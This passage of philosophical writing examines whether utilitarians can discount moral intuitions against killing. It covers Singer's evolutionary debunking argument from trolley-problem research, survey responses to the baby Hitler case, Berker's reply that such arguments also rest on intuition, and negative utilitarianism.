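Some utilitarians think that reactions against killing deserve very little weight. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer used Joshua Greene's research to argue that evolution explains why people object to pushing the man but not to turning the trolley. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so they developed a strong aversion to that sort of violence but had no chance to develop one to throwing switches. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, and concluded that people should not trust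 the aversion.

This is a good reason to discount whatever part of the reaction comes from imagining a hand over a baby's face, but not the whole objection, because many people would still object if a machine killed the child painlessly. Even in the looped-track case, where nobody touches the victim, 28 per cent of the participants in 42 countries refused to act.

Sprigge's broader complaint about fanciful examples has some experimental support, because studies of stipulated outcomes suggest people cannot simply set aside their doubts. Yet doubt alone would not lead a utilitarian to spare baby Hitler. Someone who privately gave the killing a 1 per cent chance of saving ten million people would still expect it to save 100,000 on average, and should refuse only if they also feared it might make things much worse. Most refusals must therefore come from that fear or from something other than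 counting lives.

Anyone who distrusts reactions to strange cases should also distrust the answers of people who would kill the child, because the 42 per cent who said yes were answering the same question as the 30 per cent who said no. Some of those who said yes may have wanted to punish Hitler, and no utilitarian should accept that motive as evidence.

Defenders of rights also reply that the case for utilitarianism rests on intuitions too. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe". Singer relied on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he considered more rational than the aversion to pushing. In "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009), the American philosopher Selim Berker objected that the experiments do not establish which features of a case are morally irrelevant. Singer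 has to decide that by intuition, so he prefers some intuitions to others rather than replacing intuition with science.

A utilitarian can accept this and still argue that general principles are safer than reactions to particular killings, because they depend less on vivid details such as physical contact. Smart had said something similar, though he admitted that conditioning might explain his feeling of benevolence too. The argument has some force against people who would refuse to kill the child with a knife but would do it by pressing a button. It has much less force against people who would refuse both, since they are also applying a general principle, that nobody may kill an innocent person.

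Evolutionary explanations do not obviously favour the utilitarian principle either. Natural selection explains why people hate pain at least as well as it explains why they protect babies. A negative utilitarian who dismisses the horror at painlessly killing an ordinary child as an evolved reflex has to explain why the belief that suffering is bad should not be dismissed for the same reason. One answer is that anyone in agony can tell directly that it is bad, whatever the origin of the feeling. This supports the claim that suffering is bad, but it does not show that nothing else matters or that killing a child is an acceptable way to reduce suffering.
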